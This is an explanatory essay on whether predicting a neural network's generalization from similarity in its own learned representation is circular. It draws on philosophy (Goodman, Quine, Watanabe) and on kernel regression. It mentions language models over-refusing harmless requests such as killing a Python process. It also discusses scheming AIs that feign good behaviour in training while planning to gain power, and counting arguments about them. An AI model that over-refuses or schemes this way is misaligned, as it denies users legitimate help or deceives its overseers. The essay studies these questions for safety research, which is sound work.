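# Is it circular to explain a neural network's generalization by similarity in its own learned representation?

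## Predicting a network's behaviour from similarity to its training data

The learned-similarity account is a way of predicting what a neural network will do in situations its training did not cover. According to the account, the network will respond to a new input as it learned to respond to the most similar training inputs, with similarity measured in the network's own learned representation. The idea interests AI safety researchers because the situations that worry them most are ones nobody can put in the training data. The main objection is that the account is circular.

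### What training leaves open

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a question, into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which compares the network's outputs on some examples with the desired outputs, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. A language model is first trained this way on an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. The base model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning.

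Generalization is what a trained network does on inputs that were not in its training data, whether or not the result is desirable. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request containing the word "kill" is generalizing from the refusals in its training data, but not in the way its developers wanted.

Training data alone never determine how a network will generalize. Suppose the data pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and 3 with 6. One learner fits a straight line through these points. Another stores the pairs and, for any new input, gives the output stored with the nearest old input. Both fit the data perfectly, but for the input 10, the first gives 20 and the second gives 6. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to extend its data in one way rather than in others that fit equally well.

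Large networks have the same freedom on a far bigger scale. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this "underspecification" in *You Are What You Eat*. Many settings of the weights reach the same low training error, but some of them solve the problem in qualitatively different ways and so behave differently on other inputs. A developer therefore cannot tell from training error alone which of these networks training has produced. They need some other way to distinguish them, and similarity is one candidate.

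### The recipe

On its way from input to output a network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, one list after another through its layers. Such a list is the network's representation of the input. A similarity measure is a rule that gives a number for how alike two inputs are, and the usual choice for representations is the cosine of the angle between them: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists,

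cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a network represents each request with just two numbers, the first high for requests about software and the second high for requests about hurting people. Its training data include "How do I close a frozen program?", at (5, 0), with a helpful answer, and "How do I poison my neighbour?", at (0, 5), with a refusal. A user then asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and the network represents this request as (4, 3). All three vectors have length 5, so the new request's cosine with the frozen-program request is (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / 25 = 0.8, and its cosine with the poisoning request is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25 = 0.6. The new request is more similar to the frozen-program request, so the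 prediction is a helpful answer. Doubling the new vector to (8, 6) wouldn't change either cosine, because cosine ignores length. If the network had represented the new request as (3, 4) instead, the two cosines would swap and the prediction would be a refusal.

The method is to represent the new input, find the training examples nearest to it, and predict the behaviour trained on those. Researchers must choose a layer, a number of neighbours and a way of weighting them, and their choices differ. For instance, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predict where harmful behaviour will appear after fine-tuning on harmful data by measuring a prompt's distance from the average of all the training prompts, rather than from individual neighbours.

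The Python question is a real example from *Think Before Refusal* (2025), in which a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 declined to answer it, saying that it could not help with illegal or harmful activities. When the model was instead fine-tuned to write out what a request was asking for before responding, it identified the question as one about programming and answered it. Someone who accepts the learned-similarity account would explain the refusal by saying that the model's representation of the question was more like (3, 4) than (4, 3), but it is unclear how they could know that except from the refusal itself.

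### Why not compare the inputs themselves?

Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to measure similarity between images, although it would be much simpler than examining the network's internals. Shifting a fine black-and-white checkerboard sideways by one square flips every pixel, even though a person sees the same pattern. Blurring a photograph changes its pixel values little but its appearance a lot. A black cat asleep on a white sheet may well be closer, pixel by pixel, to a black bag on a white sheet than to the same cat standing up.

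Overlap in words is no better a measure of similarity. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts for chatbots, consists partly of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "kill the lights". It attributes models' refusals of these requests to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models responded to the words and missed the meaning. Small models still have this problem to some extent. In one set-up in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), where the safety examples contained only a bare refusal, a model complied with just 58% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

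It is just as common for inputs with different words to have similar representations. "What is the opposite of small?" and its French translation have no words in common, so a word count would score them as unrelated. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put this question to Claude in several languages and found the same core internal features for smallness and oppositeness active in each. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found much the same, even in models trained without any English, with language-specific features appearing in the later layers. The choice of layer therefore matters, because two requests can have similar representations halfway through a network and different ones by the end.

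Predictions made from the nearest training examples depend on how similarity is measured. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) illustrates this for *data attribution*, the search for the training examples behind a given output. In one comparison, a keyword method and a method based on learned representations each picked five training examples for the same test prompt, and only two examples appeared in both sets. The keyword method's examples shared vocabulary with the prompt but had unrelated goals.

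The recipe is meant to predict the network's behaviour, not people's, so its defenders measure similarity in the network's own representation rather than asking people which inputs are alike. The similarity that matters to them is the one the network's computation uses, even if it looks odd to people. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks. Nothing in its training requires it to learn what distinguishes a dog from either, and its internal features for a dog may overlap with those for a truck. The paper counts this as a failure, and it is one if the goal is to detect the dog as unfamiliar. For the learned-similarity account, it is closer to a success. If the dog's features fall among those of trucks, the account predicts that the network will output "truck", and quite possibly it will.

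Some evidence suggests that behaviour follows similarity. In *Measuring predictability of persona evaluations*, Ho asked language models yes-or-no questions about whether they would make a given statement, and predicted each reply from the model's stored replies to the most similar statements. The predictions correlated well with the actual replies, though the correlation fell by about 0.2 when Ho excluded statements with a similarity above 0.8. The predictions failed for most models when Ho put "Hitler mode" in front of every question, which cut the average similarity to the nearest stored question from about 0.9 to 0.7. The models are now old, and Ho compared each question with ones the model had already answered, not with its training examples. The main experiment also used a separate model to measure similarity. The study therefore supports the general hunch that similar inputs produce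 similar outputs more than it supports explaining a network's behaviour by similarity to its training data in its own representation.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closer to testing whether similarity to training data predicts behaviour, because it varies the training. After fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations, models' answers shifted most on direct political questions and less on questions further from these in meaning. But the effect was not confined to political questions, since the fine-tuning also affected a separate task about gender bias.

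### Goals or training data

The cases that matter for AI safety are the ones developers cannot try out. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but no one can safely test whether it will by offering it a real one, so developers have to predict its behaviour instead.

A common way to predict a system's behaviour is to ask what goal it has. A system that aims to gain power will pursue it whenever it can, even in situations that barely resemble its training. Joe Carlsmith's report on schemers (AIs that feign good behaviour while planning to gain power) contains a "counting argument" that also reasons from goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves them all, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. More possible goals therefore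 fit a schemer than a non-schemer, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope's 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answers with a parody of the counting argument. An earlier experiment had trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and the share of those functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The counting argument therefore predicts that the network will memorize its 992 problems and fail on the rest, but such networks do generalize. Training can also find solutions that generalize badly. When other researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, they got networks that were nearly perfect in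 training and no better than chance on new inputs. Without that reward, SGD avoids such solutions. Inductive bias determines which solution training finds, and a count of functions leaves it out.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that all possible outcomes get equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. They think the rule is false in general. Someone might still apply it to goals, on the ground that goals are more fundamental than behaviour, so they also argue against what they call "goal realism", the view that a goal is a separate part of the system that explains the rest of its behaviour. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that an AI learns many habits that different contexts set off, and that "goal" is a word people use afterwards to sum up the pattern. On this view, we can predict an AI's goals from its training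 data, because a model that imitates the data well will show the goals that the data illustrate. Belrose and Pope concede that this leaves a large gap, because training data contain conflicting patterns and it is an open question which of them a model will follow in unfamiliar situations. They name no similarity measure that could settle the question. The learned-similarity account gives a definite answer, which is that the model will follow the pattern from the nearest training inputs.

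An example from the comments on the essay shows why predicting behaviour from similarity requires a measure of similarity. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The network learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. "Get the coin" and "go right" fit the original data equally well, so a goal realist could not have predicted which one the network would learn. But a level with the coin in the middle resembles the training levels in layout and differs from them in the coin's position, so someone relying on similarity could not have predicted the behaviour either without knowing which of the two had more influence on the network's behaviour.

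Several commenters replied to the parody that simpler functions correspond to more settings of the network's weights, so a count over weights does predict generalization and may still predict bad goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, mostly agrees with Belrose and Pope, arguing that any count depends on how one divides up the possibilities, but it grants that such arguments carry some evidence. That seems about right. The parody defeats counts that treat every function equally, and the remaining dispute is about how much each function should count, which is a question of inductive bias.

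Others talk about goals without being realists about them. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris treat a motivation as a model of a system's input-output behaviour that helps to predict its decisions. They don't claim that any part of the network is shaped like a motivation. The follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why they keep the concept. A system that pursues reward and a system that pursues long-term power may behave identically throughout training, then very differently once deployed. Someone predicting from training data alone may be unable to distinguish the two systems, because they could share every training example. The learned-similarity account can distinguish them only if their representations differ.

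Recent work supports predicting a model's behaviour from its inferred mental states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's beliefs from some of its responses and used them to predict its actions, including in subject areas not used to fit the predictor. The predictions were significantly less accurate for less capable models. Goals, however, are also difficult to measure, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively.

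*Understanding and controlling LLM generalization*, a later research agenda, proposes studying which of several policies with similar training error a language model tends to learn by default, leaving aside the metaphysics of goals. It calls these tendencies "generalization propensities". It suggests pairing a narrow training signal with a test for some broad trait, collecting many such pairs, and seeing which changes to training, such as filtering the data, alter the result. The motive is again safety. Behavioural tests have trouble catching a schemer, so a default tendency towards honest policies would be a valuable fallback. But a catalogue of propensities records how models have already generalized, and predicting a new case requires a quantity that is available before the result is known.

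Similarity seems to be that quantity as long as it can be measured independently of the network. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives an easy example with forks. If a vision network has trained on forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork is just outside the data in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below in strange light is far outside in several. Anyone can count tines, but as a commenter on the post pointed out, nobody has a comparable list of respects for text. The commenter considered using the model's own perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, but objected that this "seems tautological", since the inputs far from the training data are just the ones the model is not familiar with.

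According to the circularity objection, the only evidence that a network represents two inputs as similar is that it generalizes from one to the other. If so, explaining the generalization by the similarity only restates the network's inductive bias and predicts nothing.

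## The charge of circularity, step by step

The circularity charge has five premises and a conclusion, listed below. Different critics of the charge reject different premises.

1. The learned-similarity account predicts nothing about a new input until someone has chosen a similarity measure.
2. Whatever a network does with new inputs, some similarity measure makes the account true of it.
3. The measure the account needs belongs to the network's learned representation, which does not exist until training is over.
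4. The only evidence of what that measure is comes from how the trained network generalizes.
5. The generalization that supplies this evidence is the same generalization that the account is meant to predict.

Therefore the account fits anything the network might do. It restates the network's inductive bias and predicts nothing.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since "nearest" means nothing without a measure of distance. Supporters of the account already believe something close to premise 3, since they choose to measure similarity in the learned representation rather than in the raw inputs.

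Premise 4 is harder to reject than it first looks. Nobody can observe a person's mental representations directly, so Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) study them through similarity, relying on the fact that every similarity function over a set of items corresponds to some implicit representation of them. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its activations, but a researcher still has to choose a layer and a rule for comparing its activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also points out that the part of the network that turns a representation into an output typically depends on only a few aspects of that representation.

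Suppose the network's representation in the Python example has a third number, which is high when the user types without capital letters and which nothing later in the network uses. The frozen-program request is now (5, 0, 0), the poisoning request is (0, 5, 12) and the request to kill a Python process is (4, 3, 12). The Python request's cosine with the frozen-program request falls from 0.8 to 0.31, and its cosine with the poisoning request rises from 0.6 to 0.94. The account now predicts a refusal, although the network's answer cannot have changed. In a network this small, we could inspect the weights and discover that the third number is unused. In a large one, with dozens of layers between the representation and the output, the easiest way to find out which numbers matter is to see which choice of numbers gives predictions that match the network's answers, as premise 4 describes.

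### Some measure always fits

Premise 2 has a short proof. Suppose the training data contain two items, A with the answer +1 and B with the answer −1. Two networks learn both answers. We then give them two new items, C and D. Network 1 answers +1 to C and −1 to D, and network 2 gives the opposite answers.

Next, we use each network's output as its representation. This is more reasonable than it may sound, because the output is the last list of activations the network computes, here a list of one number. In network 1, the representation of C is (1), the same as that of A, so its cosine with A is 1 and its cosine with B is −1. The nearest training item is A, and the account correctly predicts +1. Similarly, D is nearest to B, and the account correctly predicts −1. In network 2, C is nearest to B and D is nearest to A, and both predictions are again correct, so the account is true of both networks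 and rules out neither.

The number of items makes no difference. Suppose a network has learned its training data and responds to every new input with a response found in those data. Then the output measure always matches the new input to a training example with the same response, and the recipe returns that response. If the possible responses are "comply" and "refuse", the account fits a chatbot that refuses only dangerous requests, one that refuses only requests about gardening, and one that refuses at random.

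Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, use almost the same construction in a debate about whether people classify things by applying rules or by comparing them with remembered examples. Any rule becomes a case of similarity if two inputs are defined as 0 apart when the rule gives them the same output and 1 apart when it does not. They conclude that a measure derived from generalization after the fact has no explanatory value. Otherwise, they remark, we could credit water with similarity-based processing because similar rocks make similar splashes.

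They also try to rule the construction out by appealing to what similarity ordinarily means. It depends on common properties, it comes in degrees, and nothing is as similar to a thing as the thing itself. The 0-or-1 measure fails these conditions, but it meets them if we add a tenth of some ordinary graded distance between the inputs, scaled from 0 to 1. Inputs with the same output are then at most 0.1 apart and inputs with different outputs at least 1 apart, so the modified measure still fits perfectly.

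Hahn and Chater also set a stricter condition, that a process counts as similarity-based only if it matches a representation of the new item against stored representations. Standard neural networks don't meet this condition, because they don't store their past inputs. Similar inputs do tend to produce similar outputs in a network, but Hahn and Chater attribute this to overlapping patterns of activation and deny that the network computes any similarity. The learned-similarity account is compatible with all this. It requires the later layers to respond alike to similar activations, but the researcher, not the network, compares them. The account's content then has to come from how the researcher arrives at the similarity measure, because the meaning of "similar" doesn't rule out measures that fit whatever the network does.

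### Vectors fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher measures the four items in some other way, before anyone sees how either network answers C and D, and gets A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.9, 0.2) and D = (0.3, 0.8). The cosines now fit one network's answers better than the other's.

| New item | Cosine with A (+1) | Cosine with B (−1) | Prediction | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
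| C | 0.976 | 0.217 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| D | 0.351 | 0.936 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The account predicts network 1's answers and rules out network 2's. It is compatible with all four possible pairs of answers to C and D if it uses the output measure, but with only one pair if it uses these vectors.

The account rules out some behaviour only if the researcher measures the vectors independently, without using the behaviour to be predicted, and then stands by the measurement. If C had been (0.2, 0.9) and D had been (0.8, 0.3), the account would have predicted network 2, but someone who already knew how network 2 behaved could easily have chosen those numbers to fit. Independent measurement doesn't help if the network turns out to behave like network 2 and the researcher responds that it must have represented C and D differently from what the measured vectors suggested. The researcher is then inferring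 similarity from behaviour again, and the account excludes nothing.

Independence is partly a matter of degree. Li and colleagues measured distances in the base model before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model's behaviour could not have affected the activations. But their headline results are for the layer whose distances correlated best with that behaviour. Choosing among dozens of layers leaves some room to fit the results after the fact, though probably not much here, because the correlation also appeared at many other layers.

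### Three complaints under one name

People who call the account circular may mean that it is compatible with any behaviour, that it predicts nothing in advance, or that it explains nothing. An account can have one of these faults without the others.

The account rules something out only if some answer to D would have counted against it. No answer would have under the output measure, but some would under a measure taken from a hidden layer, because a network's internal similarities need not match its behaviour. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) gives an example from simple linear networks. Items that the network treated alike also had similar internal representations when training began from small weights, but this match broke down when training began from large weights. A network can therefore treat inputs alike without representing them as similar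 in a particular hidden layer, so the claim that it does one is different from the claim that it does the other.

An account that rules out many outcomes may still come too late to be useful. Suppose a researcher commits to the middle layer and the cosine before training starts, but can't measure anything until the network is trained. The result could refute the account, so the first complaint fails. But the measurement comes too late to help a developer decide whether to train the network, and anyone who wants to know how the trained network will answer a harmless question can run it and see. A theorem by Pedro Domingos, discussed in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022), is a more extreme case. It defines the similarity between two inputs as a sum over the whole course of training, so nobody can calculate it until training has finished.

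The measurement would still be useful for cases that developers cannot test, because they can compute the network's activations for a description of a catastrophic option without giving the network that option. "In advance" can therefore mean before training or only before the behaviour, and the second may be enough for a safety researcher.

An independent measurement is enough to answer the charge that the account forbids nothing, and an early one answers the charge that it predicts nothing in advance. But the charge that it explains nothing could still be right even if its advance predictions were excellent, because a quantity can predict a behaviour without being the reason for it.

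The conclusion is less damaging than the words "restates the network's inductive bias" suggest. If someone could state a network's inductive bias before training, precisely enough to predict its responses to particular inputs, AI safety researchers would find that very useful. The restatement is worthless only when it is made after the behaviour is observed and would have fit any other behaviour equally well.

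### Goodman on similarity

The charge has roots in a general suspicion of similarity that philosophers developed without neural networks in mind. Its best-known advocate, Nelson Goodman, argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that a statement that two things are similar is incomplete until someone says in what respects. At an airport check-in desk, a spectator may group the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner, and none of these groupings is the correct one.

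The same problem affects predictions. Goodman grants that the future will be like the past, because whatever happens will be like the past in some way. For the earlier pairs (1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6), any output for the input 10 lies on some curve that also passes through those three points, so any output continues the pattern in some way. Similarity to past cases therefore can't determine what we should predict. Goodman suspects instead that our standards of similarity are based on our habits of prediction. Applied to a network, this idea is very close to premise 4.

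His most famous illustration is the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If the first emerald examined after that date resembles the earlier ones in being green, it will be green, but if it resembles them in being grue, it will be blue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. "Green" would seem artificial to them, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. The same argument defends Network 2, which looks perverse only to someone who already thinks that C is like A.

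Specifying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman thinks it also makes the notion of similarity unnecessary. If the Python request is like the frozen-program request in being about software, we can just say that both are about software. He concludes that in philosophy, similarity tends either to vanish under analysis or "to require for its explanation just what it purports to explain".

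The first half of that dilemma shouldn't worry anyone who studies networks. Suppose a researcher finds, before testing the Python request, that the network's refusals depend only on whether a request is about software. The researcher can then make a definite prediction about the Python request, with or without the word "similarity". The second half of the dilemma is the circularity charge.

### Quine and the ugly duckling

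The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that learning requires a standard of similarity that exists before any learning. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without such a standard, Quine says, all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different, and no animal could ever form a habit. In machine learning terms, this prior standard is a form of inductive bias.

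Quine's evidence that the animal finds the ellipse more similar is that it responds to the ellipse. If this were his only evidence, the charge of circularity would apply to animals as much as to networks. But Quine also thinks natural selection presumably produced the sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature well enough for simple expectations to succeed. That gives a reason to expect one spacing over another without watching the animal's responses. He also says that people's standards of similarity change as they mature and eventually come to depend on scientific theory, which takes them even further from the untutored response to a circle.

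Satosi Watanabe proved a version of the claim that everything would be equally alike without a prior standard, and named it the theorem of the ugly duckling. Any two different things share the same number of predicates if we count every possible predicate. Blumson sets out the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, and the four items from before are enough to show how it works.

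If every way of grouping A, B, C and D counts as a property, including "is either A or C", there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, counting the empty grouping. Four of them contain both A and C: {A, C}, {A, B, C}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Four also contain both B and C: {B, C}, {A, B, C}, {B, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}. C therefore shares as many properties with B as with A, and a prediction based on counting shared properties is a tie. With n items, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Each member of a pair also has 2ⁿ⁻² properties that the other lacks, so the two always share one third of the properties that either has. By this measure, all pairs are equally similar.

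Blumson considers several ways to rule out predicates like "is either A or C" as real properties and finds that none of them avoids the result. If only the most specific predicates count, for example, no two different things have any property in common, and every pair is equally dissimilar. He instead keeps all the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are. Goodman had anticipated this idea and dismissed it, because importance changes with every shift of context and interest.

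A weighting of properties is much less mysterious in a neural network, where a representation such as (0.9, 0.2) makes some distinctions large and others small, and ignores the rest. The theorem shows that a learner has to get such a weighting from somewhere, because logic and a list of the items don't supply one. The "grue" example shows the same thing, and Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both cases. But neither case establishes premise 4, which says that the weighting can't be found by looking at anything other than the generalization it is meant to predict.

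### A reply to Goodman

The philosophers Lieven Decock and Igor Douven argued in 2011 that Goodman's critique contains valuable insights but doesn't justify dismissing similarity. Goodman's target, as they see it, was an old geometrical model in which every pair of objects has one fixed distance whatever the context. They point to two later theories that let similarity vary with context and are still exact. Peter Gärdenfors replaced the single space with many, such as one for colour and one for shape, and in any given context only some of them are relevant. Amos Tversky represented each object as a set of features and defined the similarity of a to b as

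s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A \ B) − β f(B \ A),

where A and B are now the feature sets of a and b. The formula adds up the features that the objects have in common and subtracts those that only one of them has. The function f says how much each set of features matters, and θ, α and β set the balance between common and distinctive features. All of these can change with the context. Decock and Douven also question the assumption behind Goodman's own version of the counting argument, which is that every set of objects corresponds to a property.

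Similarity can be relative to a context without being vague or useless. But this doesn't answer the circularity charge, because an exact formula can still have adjustable parts. For example, suppose the Python request has the features "software" and "violent word", the frozen-program request has only "software", and the poisoning request has "violent word" and "harm to people". In this example, θ, α and β are all 1, and f adds up the weights of the features in a set.

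If "software" has weight 3 and the other features have weight 1, the Python request scores 3 − 1 = 2 with the frozen-program request and 1 − 3 − 1 = −3 with the poisoning request, so Tversky's formula predicts a helpful answer. If "violent word" has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, the scores are 1 − 3 = −2 and 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so it predicts a refusal. The formula is precise in both cases, but a researcher who sets the weights after reading the network's answer can get either result from it. To make a prediction that could fail, the researcher has to obtain the weights beforehand.

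### Which premise each reply denies

The proof establishes premise 2, and the replies to the charge do not challenge premise 1. They focus on the three premises about where the measure comes from.

Psychologists faced the same charge long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Paul Meehl answered it for rewards and Roger Shepard for similarity, and both answers amount to denying premise 5. Even if behaviour is the only evidence of similarity, a researcher can infer similarities from one set of responses and test them on another.

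Researchers who calculate similarity before any training deny premise 3. A network's design and random starting weights already make some inputs more alike than others, and under certain conditions that initial similarity may be enough to predict what the trained network will do. Researchers who measure similarity in a base model deny the premise only for fine-tuning, because the base model already has a learned representation they can measure before fine-tuning begins.

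One can deny premise 4 by measuring similarity in a proxy model, a smaller or cheaper model studied in place of the target network. The evidence then comes from the proxy's representation, so it can be collected before the target network has produced any answers, or even before it exists.

With any of these replies, someone who measures similarity early, or in another model, needs separate evidence that it is close enough to the similarity that governs the trained network's behaviour. Fine-tuning may rearrange the representation, and a small model may not represent the distinctions that a large one does. Experiments can test whether the two similarities are close enough, and may show that they aren't.

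## When a similarity measure and an inductive bias are the same thing

The circularity charge is that the learned-similarity account only restates the network's inductive bias. This is hard to check for a real network, because nobody can write its bias down. We can check it for kernel regression, a simpler learner in which similarity and inductive bias are almost the same thing. Kernel regression still makes definite predictions, some of which turn out to be wrong, so restating a bias is not enough to make an account empty.

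### Bias as missing premises

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis, apart from consistency with the data, for choosing one generalization over another. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and broaden it. Mitchell's later, formal definition is stricter. A learner's answer to a new input usually doesn't follow from its training data, and the learner's inductive bias is the smallest set of assumptions B that would make it follow:

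(B and D and x) ⊢ L(x, D), for every new input x.

Here D is the training data, L(x, D) is the learner's answer to x after training on D, and ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left.

The two earlier learners fitted the same three pairs of numbers but gave 20 and 6 for the input 10. The answer 20 follows from the pairs if we add the assumption that the output is a linear function of the input. The answer 6 follows if we assume instead that every input has the same output as the nearest stored input. Neither learner has to contain a statement of its assumption. The added assumption, B, describes what the learner does from the outside, and so does the similarity measure in the learned-similarity account.

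Mitchell requires the same bias B to work for any training data the learner might receive, so B can't just be a list of the learner's answers, such as "C gets +1 and D gets −1". If we retrained network 1 with the answers to inputs A and B swapped, it might well swap its answers to C and D too, and the list would be wrong. A bias therefore has to describe how the learner's answers depend on its training data.

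Any learner that answers new questions must make assumptions. The "no-free-lunch" theorems explain why. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oats that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose a learner has found out whether six of the kinds are tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers for the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. On average, it gets half its predictions wrong, the same as random guessing.

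The average treats all four cases as equally likely, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald say amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that real problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks' biases suit that structure well. The theorems therefore show that a learner that beats guessing owes its success partly to its bias, but not that all learners are equally good.

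### Kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the answer to a new input x with the formula

f(x) = k(x, X) (K + cI)⁻¹ y.

X is the list of n training inputs, and y is the list of their answers. The kernel k takes two inputs and gives their similarity. k(x, X) is a row of n numbers, the similarities between the new input x and each training input, and K is the n-by-n table of similarities among the training inputs. I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s everywhere else, so adding cI to K adds the number c to each training input's similarity to itself. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse.

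Multiplying the last two factors gives one weight for each training example, α = (K + cI)⁻¹ y, and the prediction becomes a sum,

f(x) = α₁ k(x₁, x) + … + αₙ k(xₙ, x).

Each training example contributes in proportion to its similarity to the new input. This is a version of the learned-similarity recipe that uses every training example instead of only the nearest ones. Here, though, the researcher supplies the similarity measure, and the learner doesn't change it.

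We can try the formula on the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.9, 0.2) and D = (0.3, 0.8), with the cosine as the kernel and c = 0. A and B are at right angles, so K is the identity matrix and the weights are simply the training answers, +1 for A and −1 for B. The predictions are

f(C) = 0.976 − 0.217 = 0.759,
f(D) = 0.351 − 0.936 = −0.585.

The signs match network 1's answers, as they did when we looked only at the nearest training item.

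If k instead counts shared properties, as in the ugly duckling theorem, the contributions of A and B cancel, and f(C) and f(D) are both 0.

To avoid such ties, *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) gives a grouping more weight if a shorter computer program can generate it. This weighting is both a measure of similarity and a bias towards simplicity.

### The same formula as a belief

Kernel regression can be derived without mentioning similarity. Suppose we have beliefs about the unknown function f that gives the true answers. We can express these beliefs as a Gaussian process, which treats the value of f at each input as a random quantity and gives any finite number of these quantities a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If all the averages are zero, we only need to specify the covariance k(x, x′), which measures how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together.

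Using the cosine as the covariance means assuming, before seeing any answers, that f(A) and f(C) have a correlation of 0.976. A function drawn at random from this prior gives A and C answers with the same sign about 93 per cent of the time, compared with only about 57 per cent for B and C.

Now suppose the training answers are the true values plus independent random errors, or noise, with variance c. We want to guess f(x) with a weighted sum of those answers, w · y. The average squared error of the guess is

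k(x, x) − 2 w · k(x, X) + w · (K + cI) w,

and it is smallest when w = (K + cI)⁻¹ k(x, X). Putting this w into w · y gives the kernel regression formula. For Gaussian quantities, the best guess of this kind is also the average value of f(x) given the training answers. Kernel regression's prediction is therefore the average prediction of a Gaussian process whose prior covariance is k and whose noise variance is c. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, trace this equivalence back to work from 1970 and give a general proof.

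Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, write that the covariance function "encodes our assumptions about the function" we want to learn and also "defines nearness or similarity". If we assume the Gaussian process with its k and c, and assume that the learner reports the average, every prediction follows from the data by deduction. In Mitchell's terms, the similarity measure is therefore one of the premises in B.

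Not every similarity measure can have this second reading. Covariance is symmetric, so Tversky's formula doesn't qualify when it makes A more similar to B than B is to A. Covariances also have to be consistent with each other. If the values at P and Q have a correlation of 0.9, and so do the values at Q and R, then those at P and R must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Someone could rate the first two pairs 0.9 and still rate P and R as completely dissimilar, but no prior belief would match all three ratings. Similarity and bias are exactly the same thing only for kernels that meet these conditions.

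### The part of the bias that similarity leaves out

Even with a suitable kernel, k is not the whole bias, because the formula also contains c. If we set c = 1 in the example, the similarities between the items stay the same, but K + cI becomes twice the identity matrix. This halves both weights, and the predictions shrink to f(C) = 0.380 and f(D) = −0.293.

The signs haven't changed either, but they are now much less certain under the Gaussian process. When c = 0, the answers to A and B determine f(C) completely. When c = 1, there is still about a 30 per cent chance that f(C) is negative.

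With other data, c can reverse the prediction. Suppose the training data include two near-copies of the frozen-program question, each with a helpful answer (+1), and one poisoning question with a refusal (−1). The near-copies have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the poisoning question. A new request has a similarity of 0.5 to each near-copy and 0.6 to the poisoning question. The formula gives

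f(new) = (0.5 + 0.5) / (1.9 + c) − 0.6 / (1 + c).

If c = 0, this is 0.526 − 0.6 = −0.074, a refusal. If c = 1, it is 0.345 − 0.3 = 0.045, a helpful answer. We can think of c as noise in the training answers. Two near-copies count for little more than one example when the answers are exact, but they are better evidence than one when the answers are noisy. A researcher who measured all the similarities perfectly would still need c to know whether the prediction was a refusal or a helpful answer.

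Choosing c is a form of regularization, which means limiting how far a learner will go to fit its training data. Kernel regression can also be defined as the function that minimizes

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ ‖f‖²,

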